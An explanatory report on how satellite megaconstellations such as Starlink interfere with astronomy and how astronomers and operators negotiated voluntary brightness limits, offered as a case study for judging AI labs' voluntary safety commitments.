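# Astronomers, satellite megaconstellations and the case for relying on AI labs' voluntary commitments

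## Why satellites trouble telescopes, and what counts as a voluntary fix

On 23 May 2019 the American rocket company SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, a fleet intended to offer internet access everywhere on Earth. Starlink became the first large megaconstellation, a fleet of hundreds to many thousands of satellites in low Earth orbit that one operator runs as a single system. For the first few nights the 60 satellites flew in a line and looked from the ground like a string of bright lights moving across the sky. Marco Langbroek, a satellite tracker in the Netherlands, shouted as he filmed them, Universe Today reported. At the Lowell Observatory in Arizona, Victoria Girgis had a small telescope pointed at distant galaxies for a group of visitors when the satellites passed. They left more than two dozen streaks across the picture and made it useless, according to GBH's *Astronomers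 Worry That Elon Musk's New Satellites Will Ruin The View* (2019).

The satellites' brightness surprised astronomers. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, responded on 27 May that 4,900 satellites were already in orbit and that Starlink would have roughly 0% impact on advances in astronomy. McDowell (2020), in *The Low Earth Orbit Satellite Population and Impacts of the SpaceX Starlink*, called this rather misleading. People can normally see only large satellites in low orbits with the naked eye, and fewer than 400 such objects were in orbit before the launch. By March 2020, after six launches, Starlink satellites outnumbered all the others in that group.

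SpaceX also said in 2019 that the satellites would grow dimmer as they climbed, and that it was looking for other ways to reduce the glare. No law on satellite brightness required it to do so. McDowell told the American broadcaster NPR that there was room for a cooperative effort without regulation, though he also wanted a worldwide discussion of the night sky. Astronomers and operators have mostly cooperated without regulation since then, so the case is a useful test of how far outsiders can rely on companies to limit a harm voluntarily.

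Williams, Boley and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Skies and the Earth-Space Environment*, group satellites with oil, plastics, insecticides and CFCs. They describe a pattern in which a technology spreads because it is useful, the damage is discovered late, and the industry adopts voluntary measures while largely continuing its main activity. They are astronomers and space-policy scholars with a stake in the outcome, and they sketch the pattern in a paragraph without testing it. Still, anyone who reads the satellite record favourably has to address the suspicion that it fits this pattern.

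Artificial intelligence raises the same question. The labs building the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards or hold back if they find them. The labs wrote the terms of these promises, and made many of them before any law required it. In both industries, companies move faster than regulators, and the people exposed to the harm can often do little except try to persuade the companies to change. The satellite case is older, though, and anyone with a suitable camera can check whether the satellites have become fainter.

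### Sunlight, shadow and orbit height

Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 kilometres. Optical telescopes pick up satellites there by the sunlight they reflect, so a satellite must be in sunlight while the telescope is in the dark. That happens mostly in twilight. Soon after sunset, the ground is in Earth's shadow but a satellite 550 kilometres up is still in sunlight. As the Sun sinks further, the shadow rises and the lowest satellites go dark first. Before dawn, this happens in reverse.

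Hainaut and Williams (2020), in *Impact of satellite constellations on astronomical observations with ESO telescopes*, worked out the geometry. A satellite straight overhead goes dark when the Sun is at an angle *a* below the horizon, where

cos *a* = R / (R + h)

with R the radius of the Earth (about 6,375 kilometres) and h the height of the satellite. At 550 kilometres the fraction comes to 0.92 and the angle to 23 degrees. Astronomers count the sky as fully dark once the Sun is 18 degrees down, so a satellite at that height still shines for a while after serious observing has begun. Satellites low in the sky on the Sun's side stay lit longer still, the last of them until the Sun has sunk to twice the angle.

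Height therefore matters a great deal. In *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026) modelled a night in October 2024 with 11.2 hours of darkness at an observatory in Ontario. The table shows the hours from their model beside the angles from the formula.

| Height of orbit | Sun's angle below the horizon when an overhead satellite goes dark | Hours of the night with sunlit satellites in view |
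|---|---|---|
| 350 km | 18.6° | 2.6 |
| 550 km | 23.0° | 4.2 |
| 1,200 km | 32.7° | 9.8 |

Camera observations at the same site match the model for the low fleets, which make up most of today's satellites. Over 36 nights, Rayworth and colleagues recorded about 25,000 tracks, the vast majority within two hours of sunset or sunrise. The number of sunlit satellites also depends on season and latitude. McDowell simulated a Starlink fleet of 12,000 and found about six hours without sunlit satellites in the middle of a winter night at Cerro Tololo in Chile, where several large telescopes stand, but sunlit satellites throughout a summer night in London.

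The satellite trains that caused the alarm in 2019 are an extreme case of the same geometry. Newly launched satellites look very bright because they fly very low, which also means they enter Earth's shadow soon after sunset.

### The magnitude scale

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, on a scale where larger numbers mean fainter objects and five magnitudes make a factor of 100. For any two objects,

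brightness ratio = 10^(0.4 × difference in magnitude)

A satellite of magnitude 5 is about 6.3 times (10^0.8) as bright as one of magnitude 7.

McDowell takes magnitude 6 as the faintest that the naked eye can see under a dark sky. In most early reports, the first Starlink satellites were at magnitude 1 to 3, or 16 to 100 times brighter than that. In their final orbit, with their solar panels turned, most settled at around 5.5. Astronomers later asked operators to keep their satellites no brighter than magnitude 7. To meet that limit, a satellite at 5.5 would have to reflect a quarter as much light.

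A satellite of magnitude 7 is too faint to see with the naked eye, but a large telescope detects it easily. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, simulated five-minute exposures with a camera on one of the 8.2-metre telescopes at Paranal in Chile, and even the faintest satellite in low Earth orbit left a clear trail. Darkening a satellite makes its trail less destructive but doesn't remove it.

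### What a trail does to an image

A satellite in low orbit crosses about half a degree of sky each second, so it can leave a streak across the whole image during a 30-second exposure. The simplest damage is the loss of the pixels under the streak. Software can mask them, and an astronomer studying a galaxy elsewhere in the image may lose nothing.

Saturation is worse, because each pixel of a digital detector can register only so much light, and beyond that point the reading is worthless. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which has begun a ten-year survey of the southern sky, is unusually vulnerable. Its camera covers a circle of sky 3.5 degrees across with 189 detectors, and the electronics behind them sit so close together that signals leak from one to the next. According to Hainaut, a trail that saturates one detector also produces a row of parallel ghost trails, in that detector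 and in others of its group of nine. The problem starts at about magnitude 7 for a satellite at 550 kilometres, which is one reason for the limit.

Kandula, Kelvin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy for the Rubin* that counting lost pixels understates the harm. A streak's bright core has faint wings that software struggles to model or remove. When astronomers combine many exposures to reveal very dim objects, this leftover light adds up and can pass for a stream of stars or the outskirts of a galaxy. Light spilling past the edge of the mask that covers a streak can also make a row of galaxies look stretched along it, and cosmologists use such stretching to map dark matter. In the case Kandula and colleagues cite, this error stayed within the measurement's statistical uncertainty, and removing galaxies near the masks from the catalogue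 may cancel it.

False signals come from glints, which are brief flashes from flat or tumbling surfaces. In a 30-second Rubin exposure, a half-second flash of magnitude 16 would look like a steady object of magnitude 20.5, which the telescope can easily detect. A survey searching for exploding stars could mistake the flash for one. Kandula and colleagues add that Rubin had not yet collected enough data to determine whether such flashes are common.

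The damage depends heavily on the telescope. Hainaut and Williams estimated in 2020 that 26,000 satellites would ruin fewer than 1% of ordinary exposures in the first and last hours of the night, about 3% of wide-field ones, and 30 to 40% of those from a telescope like Rubin. *Impact of the SpaceX Starlink Satellites on the Zwicky Transient Facility Survey* (2022) found that the share of twilight images with a Starlink streak from a wide-field camera in California rose from under 0.5% in late 2019 to 18% in August 2021. The survey's science had not yet suffered much.

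Telescopes take few images at twilight, but some of them are irreplaceable. An asteroid whose orbit lies inside Earth's never appears far from the Sun, so a telescope can look for it only low in the sky, just after dusk or just before dawn. *A Deep and Wide Twilight Survey for Asteroids Interior to Earth* (2022) reports on a search from Chile that found two such asteroids and a third, 2022 AP7, that crosses Earth's orbit. Some of the asteroids most likely to hit Earth in the future belong to this population, and other surveys can't easily find them. *The Palomar twilight survey of 'Ayló'chaxnim, Atiras, and comets* (2024) reports on a search from California that detected 265 known near-Earth objects. Rubin has its own twilight search, at a time when Rayworth and colleagues estimate that about one exposure in three will contain a satellite trail. Observatories also take calibration images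 at twilight, and the rest of the night's data depend on them.

Radio telescopes have a different problem, because satellites transmit at all hours. *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024), from the International Astronomical Union's centre for satellite interference (IAU CPS), explains that any transmitting satellite above the horizon can add noise, because a radio dish is slightly sensitive to signals from every direction and a satellite's antenna sends a little power in every direction. Satellites' electronics also leak radio noise, which is called unintended emission.

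### Four degrees of obligation

A voluntary mitigation is a step a company takes to reduce harm to others, though no law specifically requires it. People use "voluntary" for arrangements that bind companies to very different degrees, and the satellite case includes examples from across that range.

The loosest kind of voluntary fix is a unilateral promise, in which a company announces what it means to do and can drop the plan without asking anyone. SpaceX's 2019 assurances were promises of this kind. More recently, Reflect Orbital, which wants to sell sunlight at night using thousands of large orbiting mirrors, has said it will not point the beam at observatories. Hainaut expects the mirrors to be imperfect and to scatter some light to the sides anyway, so the company could keep its promise and still brighten the sky over a telescope.

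A negotiated agreement has a second party, who helped write it and can hold the company to it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds major observatories, has signed several. One limits Starlink's interference with radio telescopes that observe between 10.6 and 10.7 gigahertz, according to NRAO's *NSF and SpaceX Finalize Radio Spectrum Coordination Agreement*. Another, from 2022, deals with visible light. According to NSF's summary, the two sides agreed to cooperate "to the extent practicable", and SpaceX undertook to keep working towards magnitude 7. Because SpaceX committed only to making an effort, a satellite of magnitude 6 would not by itself break the agreement.

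A licence condition is a duty that a regulator attaches to permission to operate, and the regulator can punish a breach. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio use of American satellites, required SpaceX to have a coordination agreement with the NSF as a condition of the licence for its second generation of satellites. The 2022 agreement met that condition, but it committed SpaceX only to try to reduce the satellites' brightness. Richard Green, a University of Arizona astronomer who has led much of the work on satellite interference, told a meeting of astronomers that SpaceX had worked on the text voluntarily just before the FCC issued the licence, according to SpaceNews. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company in that position acts from goodwill or because it expects a condition, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes for the same behaviour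 where no regulator is likely to impose one.

General law binds every operator within its reach, including those unwilling to talk to astronomers. For radio astronomy, the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, have the force of a treaty and protect certain frequency bands, though IAU CPS points out that these make up only a small part of the spectrum that radio astronomers use. For reflected sunlight, the closest equivalent is a proposed law, the EU Space Act. Article 72 of the draft would have required spacecraft to stay at magnitude 7 or fainter for their entire lifetime. A draft report in the European Parliament would delete that requirement, according to the Parliament's *EU space law*, and the law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the member states' compromise text of 5 December 2025 also dropped the figure. In May 2026 the member states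 were still negotiating the act's scope and its treatment of operators from outside the EU, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*.

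## How astronomers and operators negotiated a brightness limit

Loud complaints from astronomers after the May 2019 launch led SpaceX to make the first approach to the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main body of professional astronomers in the United States, according to Krafton (2019), in *AAS Works to Mitigate Impact of Satellite Constellations on Ground-Based Observing*. SpaceX had no previous relationship with optical astronomers because the law covers radio interference but not reflected sunlight, so the company had never had to deal with them.

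The AAS formed a working group of six. Jeff Hall of the Lowell Observatory chaired the society's committee on light pollution, radio interference and space debris. James Lowenthal and Connie Walker had campaigned for dark skies, Pat Seitzer studied orbital debris, and Joel Parriott and Kelsie Krafton came from the society's policy office. The group held its first call with SpaceX on 6 June, two weeks after the launch, and its eighth on 25 November.

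Two days after the first call, the AAS board adopted a position statement (reproduced in Liu, 2019, *AAS Issues Position Statement on Satellite Constellations*). The board expressed concern about tens of thousands of satellites and offered to work with private companies, but it didn't ask anyone to stop launching. Megan Donahue, the society's president, expected solutions that other companies could copy. Britain's Royal Astronomical Society welcomed Musk's offer to minimise the impact on astronomy in its *RAS statement on Starlink satellite constellation* (2019).

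By November, SpaceX was willing to test darker coatings, and the astronomers were trying to work out how dark the satellites needed to be. They sent seven questions to major observatories around the world and received 23 replies (American Astronomical Society, 2020). Until the replies were in, both sides aimed to meet the needs of the Rubin Observatory, the most vulnerable telescope.

Krafton also said that the AAS did not want to impede worldwide internet service, even though it would take 10 to 100 times as many low-orbit satellites as there were then. So within six months of the first launch, the astronomers had conceded the number of satellites, and the talks were about how bright each one would be.

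A second, more technical collaboration ran alongside the calls. Rubin's science team began working directly with Starlink engineers in 2019, and two SpaceX employees are among the co-authors of the resulting paper, *Mitigation of LEO Satellite Brightness and Trail Effects* (Tyson, Ivezić and colleagues, 2020). SpaceX supplied design information, predicted positions for aiming telescopes, and two test satellites: DarkSat, with blackened surfaces, and VisorSat, with a sunshade. The astronomers supplied measurements and a requirement. In one early campaign, a network of small telescopes tried eight times to photograph a single Starlink satellite and caught it four times. The team calculated from those trails that the satellite would appear at magnitude 4.5 to 5 when overhead, bright enough to create false features in Rubin's images.

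In January 2020 Patricia Cooper, then a vice president at SpaceX, joined a panel at an AAS meeting. According to SpaceNews, she told a later meeting that she had kept hearing the phrase "into the lion's den" before the panel. The discussion turned out to be polite and constructive.

### Four meetings and a permanent centre

The AAS and NOIRLab, the NSF's centre for optical and infrared astronomy, ran a workshop called SATCON1 online from 29 June to 2 July 2020. More than 250 people took part, including representatives of SpaceX, Amazon and OneWeb, according to Cosmic Log (2020). Four working groups, each chaired by an astronomer, had drafted papers in the month before. SpaceX engineers contributed to the groups, but the other companies had little influence on the outcome. Walker, Hall and colleagues (2020) meant their recommendations for the whole industry, but say in *Impact of Satellite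 Constellations on Optical Astronomy and Recommendations Toward Mitigations* that these came from astronomers and SpaceX and "no other stakeholders".

Walker and colleagues listed six ways to reduce the harm:

1. launch fewer satellites, or none
2. keep them below about 600 kilometres
3. darken them
4. turn them so that they reflect less light to the ground
5. remove the trails from images with software
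6. point telescopes away from them

Only not launching the satellites could bring their impact on astronomy to zero. The slides for NOIRLab and the American Astronomical Society's *SATCON1 Press Conference* (2020) include this option as "Don't launch them", and the working group on mitigation included "Fewer satellites" among its own recommendations. However, none of the workshop's ten formal recommendations mentions the number of satellites. The closest the report comes is a line elsewhere asking operators to use the minimum number they need for bandwidth and coverage, which lets each operator decide what it needs.

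SATCON1 left policy for later. SATCON2, which the organisers scheduled for July 2021, addressed how to put the technical advice into practice. Much of its own advice concerned data. It recommended that operators publish their satellites' positions at least every eight hours and after every manoeuvre, and that they pay for the website that would host the data.

Meanwhile, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, the International Astronomical Union and the Spanish government convened two international conferences called Dark and Quiet Skies. IAU CPS's *Consolidated Recommendations for Low-Earth Orbiting Satellite Constellation Operators* (2023) gathers the advice from all four meetings, so their wording can be compared. SATCON1 said that reflected sunlight "ideally should be" fainter than the limit. The first Dark and Quiet Skies conference asked companies to take all "commercially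 reasonable" measures to reach it. Guidelines from the second conference's industry working group ask operators to "endeavor" to reach the limit, to reduce flares "where practicable", and to turn satellites away from observatories "if operationally viable". Both Dark and Quiet Skies conferences also advised operators to minimise the number of satellites, but as a lower priority than flying low.

Participants in the second conference also noticed that operators were more likely to adopt voluntary measures if they met astronomers before finalising their designs, when changes were still cheap. Starlink was a difficult case by that standard, because SpaceX already had satellites in orbit when the talks began.

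The International Astronomical Union set up the IAU CPS in 2022 to carry on the work of the four meetings, and runs the centre with NOIRLab and the SKA Observatory, an intergovernmental radio astronomy organisation. Chris Hofer of Amazon helps to lead the centre's industry hub. In its 2024 position paper, the IAU CPS urges governments to write the brightness limit into their licensing rules, at first on a best-efforts basis. The paper's acknowledgements include Hofer and Cooper, who was by then a consultant.

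### Where magnitude 7 comes from

Two brightness thresholds lie near magnitude 7. Satellites fainter than the first are invisible to the naked eye, which protects stargazers, amateur photographers and the cultures that use the night sky. Satellites fainter than the second are dim enough for software to repair the worst damage they do to Rubin's images. The limit comes from the second threshold, which was determined in a laboratory.

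The damage in question is the ghost trails, which engineers put down to crosstalk: each detector has 16 segments with a separate channel for each, and a little of the signal in one channel leaks into the others. To measure the leak, Tyson and colleagues imitated a satellite: they projected the image of a narrow lit slit onto one of the detectors, through optics that reproduce the telescope's beam. They took several thousand exposures, with the slit at random angles and at brightnesses from 100 to 250,000 electrons per pixel. (A detector turns light into electrons and counts them.)

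The leak was at most a few parts in 10,000 of the trail's light, but that fraction varied by 10% or more as the trail grew brighter, so software can't just subtract a fixed fraction. Between some channels the leak was negative, which made the copy darker than the sky around it. Tyson and colleagues wrote a correction that uses the leak measured at each brightness. They found that it worked for trails below about 5,000 to 10,000 electrons per pixel, depending on how precisely they could measure the leak.

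An original Starlink satellite, at about magnitude 4.5, would produce a trail of around 40,000 electrons per pixel. Making the satellite ten times fainter would reduce that to about 4,000, which is within the correctable range. Ten times fainter means adding 2.5 magnitudes, which gives a limit of magnitude 7.

Hainaut connects the ghost trails with saturated detectors, but according to the laboratory figures, the trails begin at levels far below saturation. Rubin's detectors saturate at about 100,000 electrons per pixel. Tyson and colleagues calculate that a satellite at 550 kilometres would have to be about magnitude 3 or brighter to saturate them, roughly 40 times as bright as the limit allows. Walker and colleagues also describe the limit as well below saturation.

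A satellite that stays within the limit still leaves a trail in the image, at about 100 times the background noise. Tyson and colleagues thought that most science might be unaffected if there were fewer than about 48,000 satellites, in orbits of roughly 500 to 600 kilometres, and every operator met the limit. They said they could not guarantee that other companies would follow SpaceX. The target that the two sides agreed to work towards also assumed a ceiling on satellite numbers that nobody had negotiated.

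### Why the limit tightens with height

A satellite in a higher orbit crosses the sky more slowly, so its light falls on each pixel for longer. The time is roughly proportional to the height. To leave a trail of the same strength, a satellite at height *h* must therefore look fainter than one at 550 kilometres by a factor of *h*/550. On the magnitude scale, that factor becomes an addition:

limit = 7.0 + 2.5 × log₁₀(*h* / 550 km)

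At 1,200 kilometres, where OneWeb's satellites orbit, the ratio is 2.18 and its logarithm 0.339. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.85, so the limit is magnitude 7.85, which is less than half as bright as the limit at 550 kilometres. This limit may be slightly too lenient, because distant satellites are also in sharper focus, which concentrates their light on fewer pixels. Tyson and colleagues simulated both effects and concluded that a satellite at 1,200 kilometres should be magnitude 8 or fainter.

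SATCON1 published the formula without a floor, so the limit became more lenient below 550 kilometres. The second Dark and Quiet Skies conference fixed this by asking operators to meet the fainter of two limits, the formula's value or magnitude 7.0.

| Height of orbit | SATCON1 formula | Later limit (the fainter of the formula and 7.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 km | 6.51 | 7.00 |
| 550 km | 7.00 | 7.00 |
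| 700 km | 7.26 | 7.26 |
| 1,200 km | 7.85 | 7.85 |

The change mattered because SpaceX then planned to fly most of its second-generation satellites at around 350 kilometres. The first version would have allowed each of them to be about 1.6 times as bright as the second did. The limit therefore became stricter between 2020 and 2021, although many qualifications were added to the wording around it.

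The formula applies to one satellite at a time. According to SpaceNews, OneWeb's satellites averaged magnitude 7.85 in 2021, which is exactly the limit for their height. They were also visible all night in summer, which the formula doesn't account for. Kandula and colleagues recommended in 2025 that astronomers and operators develop measures for whole fleets, such as the total number of streaks or the rate of glints, to use alongside the limit for each satellite.

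SATCON1 also gave the limit in watts per steradian, a measure of the light a satellite sends in a given direction. A satellite at 550 kilometres should reflect less than 44 watts per steradian. Engineers can estimate how much a satellite will reflect before launch, using laboratory tests of its materials and a computer model of its shape.

### The agreement between the NSF and SpaceX

The 2022 agreement, which the NSF announced on 10 January 2023, takes its aims for visible light from the SATCON and Dark and Quiet Skies recommendations. In its summary, the NSF highlights the promise to work towards magnitude 7 "to the extent practicable" and two other recommendations: keeping the satellites at about 700 kilometres or lower, and publishing their positions so that observatories can plan around them.

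SpaceX gave up little on either of these points. The astronomers had asked for orbits below about 600 kilometres, a stricter limit than the agreement's 700, and SpaceX's application to the FCC already placed all 30,000 second-generation satellites below 614 kilometres. SpaceX was also publishing its satellites' positions by 2020, as Tyson and colleagues noted. On brightness, the NSF lists mirror film, a new black paint and changes to the solar panels, all of which SpaceX had already developed. The agreement therefore mostly put existing practice in writing. That has some value, because a company can't abandon a practice quietly as easily once a federal agency has published it.

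The most definite gain concerned lasers. Large telescopes shine lasers into the upper atmosphere to create artificial stars, which they use to correct for the blurring of the air. Because a laser can dazzle or damage a satellite's optics, observatories had to check with the Laser Clearinghouse and close their shutters whenever a protected satellite passed. With thousands of Starlink satellites overhead, those interruptions would have multiplied. SpaceX analysed the risk and found no risk to its satellites, according to SpaceNews, and the clearinghouse then dropped the requirement for them. This concession required little from SpaceX and no new technology. It is also easy to verify, because an observatory knows whether it still has to close its shutters.

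On brightness, however, the NSF's summary gives no date by which SpaceX must reach magnitude 7, no method for judging whether it has, and no penalty if it fails. According to the summary, NOIRLab is the point of contact and SpaceX will work with the NSF as interference arises, so if the satellites stay too bright, the two sides talk again. The FCC's licence did not supply the missing terms, because the NSF regards the signing of the agreement as having fulfilled the FCC's condition.

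The NSF has since signed agreements with other American operators. AST SpaceMobile, which is building very large satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, signed in April 2025. It committed to measures from the Dark and Quiet Skies conferences, including reducing brightness and providing accurate real-time satellite positions, according to SatNews (2025). Amazon signed in June for its internet satellites, then called Project Kuiper. Via Satellite (2025) reported that Amazon would reduce brightness through "physical design changes, attitude maneuvering and other methods" and give astronomers precise orbital data. The NSF had described SpaceX's agreement in nearly the same words, so it seems to have used the 2022 terms as a template.

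A template saves each company from negotiating from scratch, but it holds very different satellites to the same limit. AST's prototype at times reached magnitude 0, as bright as the brightest stars, so the company had to dim its satellites by about seven magnitudes, a factor of more than 600. Green had asked in 2021 how AST's satellites could meet the limit at all. Kandula and colleagues, who also list an agreement with the imaging company Planet Labs, identify another weakness, that the agreements apply only to operations based in the United States.

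### What the astronomers could bargain with

The astronomers couldn't stop a launch and had no good alternative to an agreement, so they needed the operators' help far more than the operators needed theirs. Tyson and colleagues simulated Rubin dodging satellites by pausing for ten seconds whenever one was due to cross the image, and moving on after three attempts. In 30 days, the simulated telescope took 22,662 images without dodging, 18,255 when dodging 12,000 satellites, and 5,956 when dodging 48,000, about a quarter of the original number.

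At first the astronomers did have public attention, which got SpaceX on the phone within two weeks, before they had a target or much data. But attention fades, and SpaceNews reported that attendees at the AAS meeting in June 2021 no longer found the threat nearly as urgent. The columnist, Jeff Foust, credited the progress that astronomers and SpaceX had made, though he acknowledged that the online format might have hidden what people were saying privately.

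The astronomers' expertise gave them longer-lasting influence. SpaceX could model how its satellites reflected light, but it couldn't know how much light Rubin's camera would tolerate, and it needed large telescopes to check whether its changes had worked. The astronomers' measurements gave its engineers a brightness target to design for. But this kind of influence works only on a company that wants to solve the problem, so the astronomers had no leverage over one that didn't respond to them.

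The NSF had a stronger position in 2022 because SpaceX was seeking a licence for 30,000 second-generation satellites, and the FCC had made the licence conditional on an agreement between SpaceX and the NSF. The agreement also helped SpaceX avoid an environmental review that could have delayed the fleet. The FCC decided that Starlink's effects on astronomy did not call for a review, citing SpaceX's mitigation efforts, including its coordination with the NSF, according to SpaceNews. The International Dark-Sky Association, which campaigns against light pollution, challenged that decision in court. Yet SpaceX promised the NSF only that it would try to reduce the satellites' brightness, perhaps because the FCC had asked only that an agreement exist, or because nobody yet knew how to build a satellite of magnitude 7.

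Sometimes the two sides' interests coincided. SpaceX moved satellites planned for orbits above 1,000 kilometres down to about 550, which spared astronomers a fleet that would have been visible all night. Green praised the change, which SpaceX made mainly to shorten the delay in its internet signal.

### How astronomers judged the arrangement

Most early verdicts were favourable. In June 2021 Green reported that the satellites with visors had reached about magnitude 6.5, compared with 5 for the originals. He called that "a considerable improvement" but said it hadn't quite reached the goal. When the NSF announced its agreement in January 2023, he argued that short-term progress depended entirely on voluntary cooperation, because "policy is slow", and described SpaceX as a leader for other companies. Tony Beasley, director of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, called the deal a "landmark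 agreement" in Freethink's *SpaceX puts Starlink promises to astronomers in writing*. Beasley had helped to make the agreement, and the NSF's summary thanks him for that work.

A year later, at an AAS meeting in New Orleans, the mood was more mixed. Kelsey Johnson, then the society's president, credited the companies with spending real time and money. "Industry doesn't have to play nice with us," she said, according to SpaceNews. She said the NSF agreements were no panacea but were "not nothing". She also doubted the premise of the talks, arguing that connecting people who lack internet access does not take tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites and that much of the capacity would go to entertainment. Cooper replied that the systems had real value and that gloom was paralysing.

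Green's reservation at that meeting was that astronomers could hardly campaign for a rule at magnitude 7 if no company could meet it. Two months later, the IAU CPS confirmed that no operator had yet found a way to reach the target. Green proposed writing down the industry's best efforts first and turning them into rules later, which would make the eventual rule depend on what companies volunteer in the meantime. McDowell worried more about companies that volunteer nothing, since no regulation would prevent one from launching thousands of satellites as bright as AST's prototype.

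In June 2025 the American Astronomical Society revised its 2019 position. The new version, *AAS Statement on Satellite Proliferation* (2025), still describes mitigation as joint work with satellite companies. Two months later, a workshop at the University of California, Davis, on reducing the harm that satellite fleets do to astronomy reaffirmed the brightness limit of magnitude 7. The organisers had invited SpaceX, Amazon, AST SpaceMobile and Eutelsat, which runs OneWeb, but only SpaceX attended, sending one engineer.

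## How satellites were made darker, and why some fixes were dropped

SpaceX's engineers had to design satellites as faint as magnitude 7. In slides for the Rubin Observatory, SpaceX equated that brightness with a white box with a face of 0.08 square metres, a little larger than a sheet of office paper. The first Starlink satellites had a surface of about 26 square metres, and the V2 Mini, which SpaceX began launching in 2023, has 116. Nearly all of that surface has to absorb sunlight or reflect it elsewhere, and even the brightness of the cables and brackets matters.

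### How sunlight reaches the ground

A white surface reflects light diffusely, scattering it in all directions, so some of it always reaches the ground. A mirror's reflection is specular, meaning that nearly all the light goes in one direction, and people see it only as a brief glint from the right place. *SpaceX Publishes Update on Starlink Satellite Brightness Issue* (Boucher, 2020) reprinted the company's account of what made its first satellites bright. The main sources were all white, diffuse surfaces: the flat antennas on the underside, the dish antennas on the sides, and the back of the solar array. SpaceX had made them white to keep them cool.

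The main source of a satellite's brightness changes during its life. While the satellite climbs, its solar array lies flat in front of the body to reduce drag, and the array's large white back is the main source. Once the satellite reaches its final height, the array stands upright with its back in shadow, and the antennas contribute most.

A mirror on a satellite's underside can look darker than white paint because it reflects sunlight past the Earth and into space. When the ground below is dark but the satellite is still in sunlight, the Sun's rays come from slightly below the satellite's horizontal and strike the downward-facing mirror at a shallow angle. A perfect mirror would reflect them downward at the same shallow angle. From 550 kilometres up, the edge of the Earth lies 23 degrees below the horizontal. Sunlight can't arrive from lower than that because the Earth would block it, so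 the reflected rays are never steep enough to hit the ground.

Rayworth and colleagues sorted their satellite tracks by the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, and found signs of three kinds of reflection. Tracks near 30 degrees matched light from solar arrays, those between 60 and 100 degrees matched diffuse light from the satellite's body, and those near 115 degrees matched mirror-like reflection from flat surfaces. Starlink tracks were much more concentrated near 115 degrees than those of other objects. The researchers think Starlink's large flat antennas are the likely cause, though they could not separate the antennas' effect from that of the satellites' orientation. Dark paint mainly reduces diffuse light, so it can't solve the problem of mirror-like reflection.

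### The black satellite and the sunshade

On 6 January 2020 SpaceX launched DarkSat, a partly blackened satellite, along with 59 ordinary ones, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX Tests Black Satellite to Reduce “Megaconstellation” Threat to Astronomy* (2020). SpaceX had darkened the satellite's flat and dish antennas, and put the reduction in brightness at 55%. That is 0.87 magnitudes, enough to dim a satellite from magnitude 5.5 to about 6.4. Pat Seitzer, a member of the AAS working group, gave a similar reduction, by a factor of about two and a half, in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to debut satellite-dimming sunshade on Starlink launch next month*. A team using a telescope in Chile found DarkSat half as bright as a standard satellite. McDowell considered DarkSat essentially a dead end, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Dark Satellites Are Still Too Bright for Astronomers*.

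The coating also caused overheating. Black surfaces absorb sunlight, and a satellite has no air around it to carry the heat away. According to SpaceNews, Cooper, the former SpaceX vice president, recalled people telling the company to "just paint everything black, dummy", and said SpaceX knew this wouldn't work because of the heat. In a later document, *Second Generation Starlink Satellites*, SpaceX said it dropped the paint because the paint was less effective than it wanted. Both reasons can be true, since DarkSat would have missed magnitude 7 even if it had stayed cool.

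SpaceX's next design, VisorSat, kept the white antennas but shaded them with a flat visor made of dark foam that let radio waves through. The visor lay against the body during launch, then unfolded to keep sunlight off the underside. The first VisorSat flew in June 2020, and SpaceX fitted visors to every satellite in the next two batches before astronomers had made any detailed observations of the design.

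The visor made the satellites about three times fainter, according to a review of the measurements by Mallama, Hornig and colleagues (2023), *Assessment of Brightness Mitigation Practices for Starlink Satellites*. As a side effect, however, VisorSats brightened by at least half a magnitude once every 129 seconds on average, compared with once every 622 seconds for the original design.

SpaceX dropped the visor when it added lasers that pass data between satellites. These links let Starlink serve remote places with no ground station nearby. The visor let radio waves through but blocked the laser beams. SpaceX (2022) gave this reason in a letter to the FCC, and added that the visor caused a lot of drag, so each satellite had to use more fuel to reach its orbit and stay there. Amazon also developed a sunshade and then abandoned it.

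Cooper said that SpaceX had fitted visors to more than 4,500 satellites, and she thought critics gave the company too little credit for an industrial effort on that scale. The effort was considerable, but her number is too high. By early 2023, when SpaceX had already stopped fitting visors, it had launched only about 4,000 satellites in total, and many of those never had one.

### Mirrors underneath, black paint elsewhere

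SpaceX replaced the visor with a mirror film on the underside of its satellites. The film is a stack of many thin plastic layers that bend light by different amounts. Light reflected at the boundaries between layers combines into a strong reflection, while radio waves pass through to and from the antennas. Thin coatings of titanium dioxide and silicon dioxide protect the plastic from ultraviolet light and from corrosive oxygen atoms at the satellites' altitude.

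The first version of the film scattered more light than the visor's black foam. Mallama and colleagues reported that satellites with the film were about half a magnitude brighter than VisorSats, though still 0.8 magnitudes fainter than the originals. The second version, which SpaceX developed for its second-generation satellites, is much better. SpaceX told the FCC that this version was ten times as effective for an observer directly below, and in its slides it claimed a fiftyfold reduction in diffuse scatter.

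In other slides, SpaceX calculated that a satellite would be much dimmer with the new film than with the visor for most of its pass over the dark side of the Earth, but brighter just before it entered shadow. At that point the reflected beam passes closest to the ground, and light scattered slightly to one side of it can reach observers. The calculation assumed that the film covered the satellite's whole underside.

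In practice, the film can't cover the whole satellite body. *Simulated impact on LSST data of Starlink V1.5 and V2 satellites* (Kandula, Tyson and colleagues, 2025) modelled the body as 97.5% film and 2.5% bare aluminium. The aluminium contributed most of the light that observers saw from the body. Two of the paper's four authors work for SpaceX, which gave them access to details of the satellite that outsiders lack. Their model still missed the measured brightness by 0.74 magnitudes on average, and it did worst with the brightest satellites.

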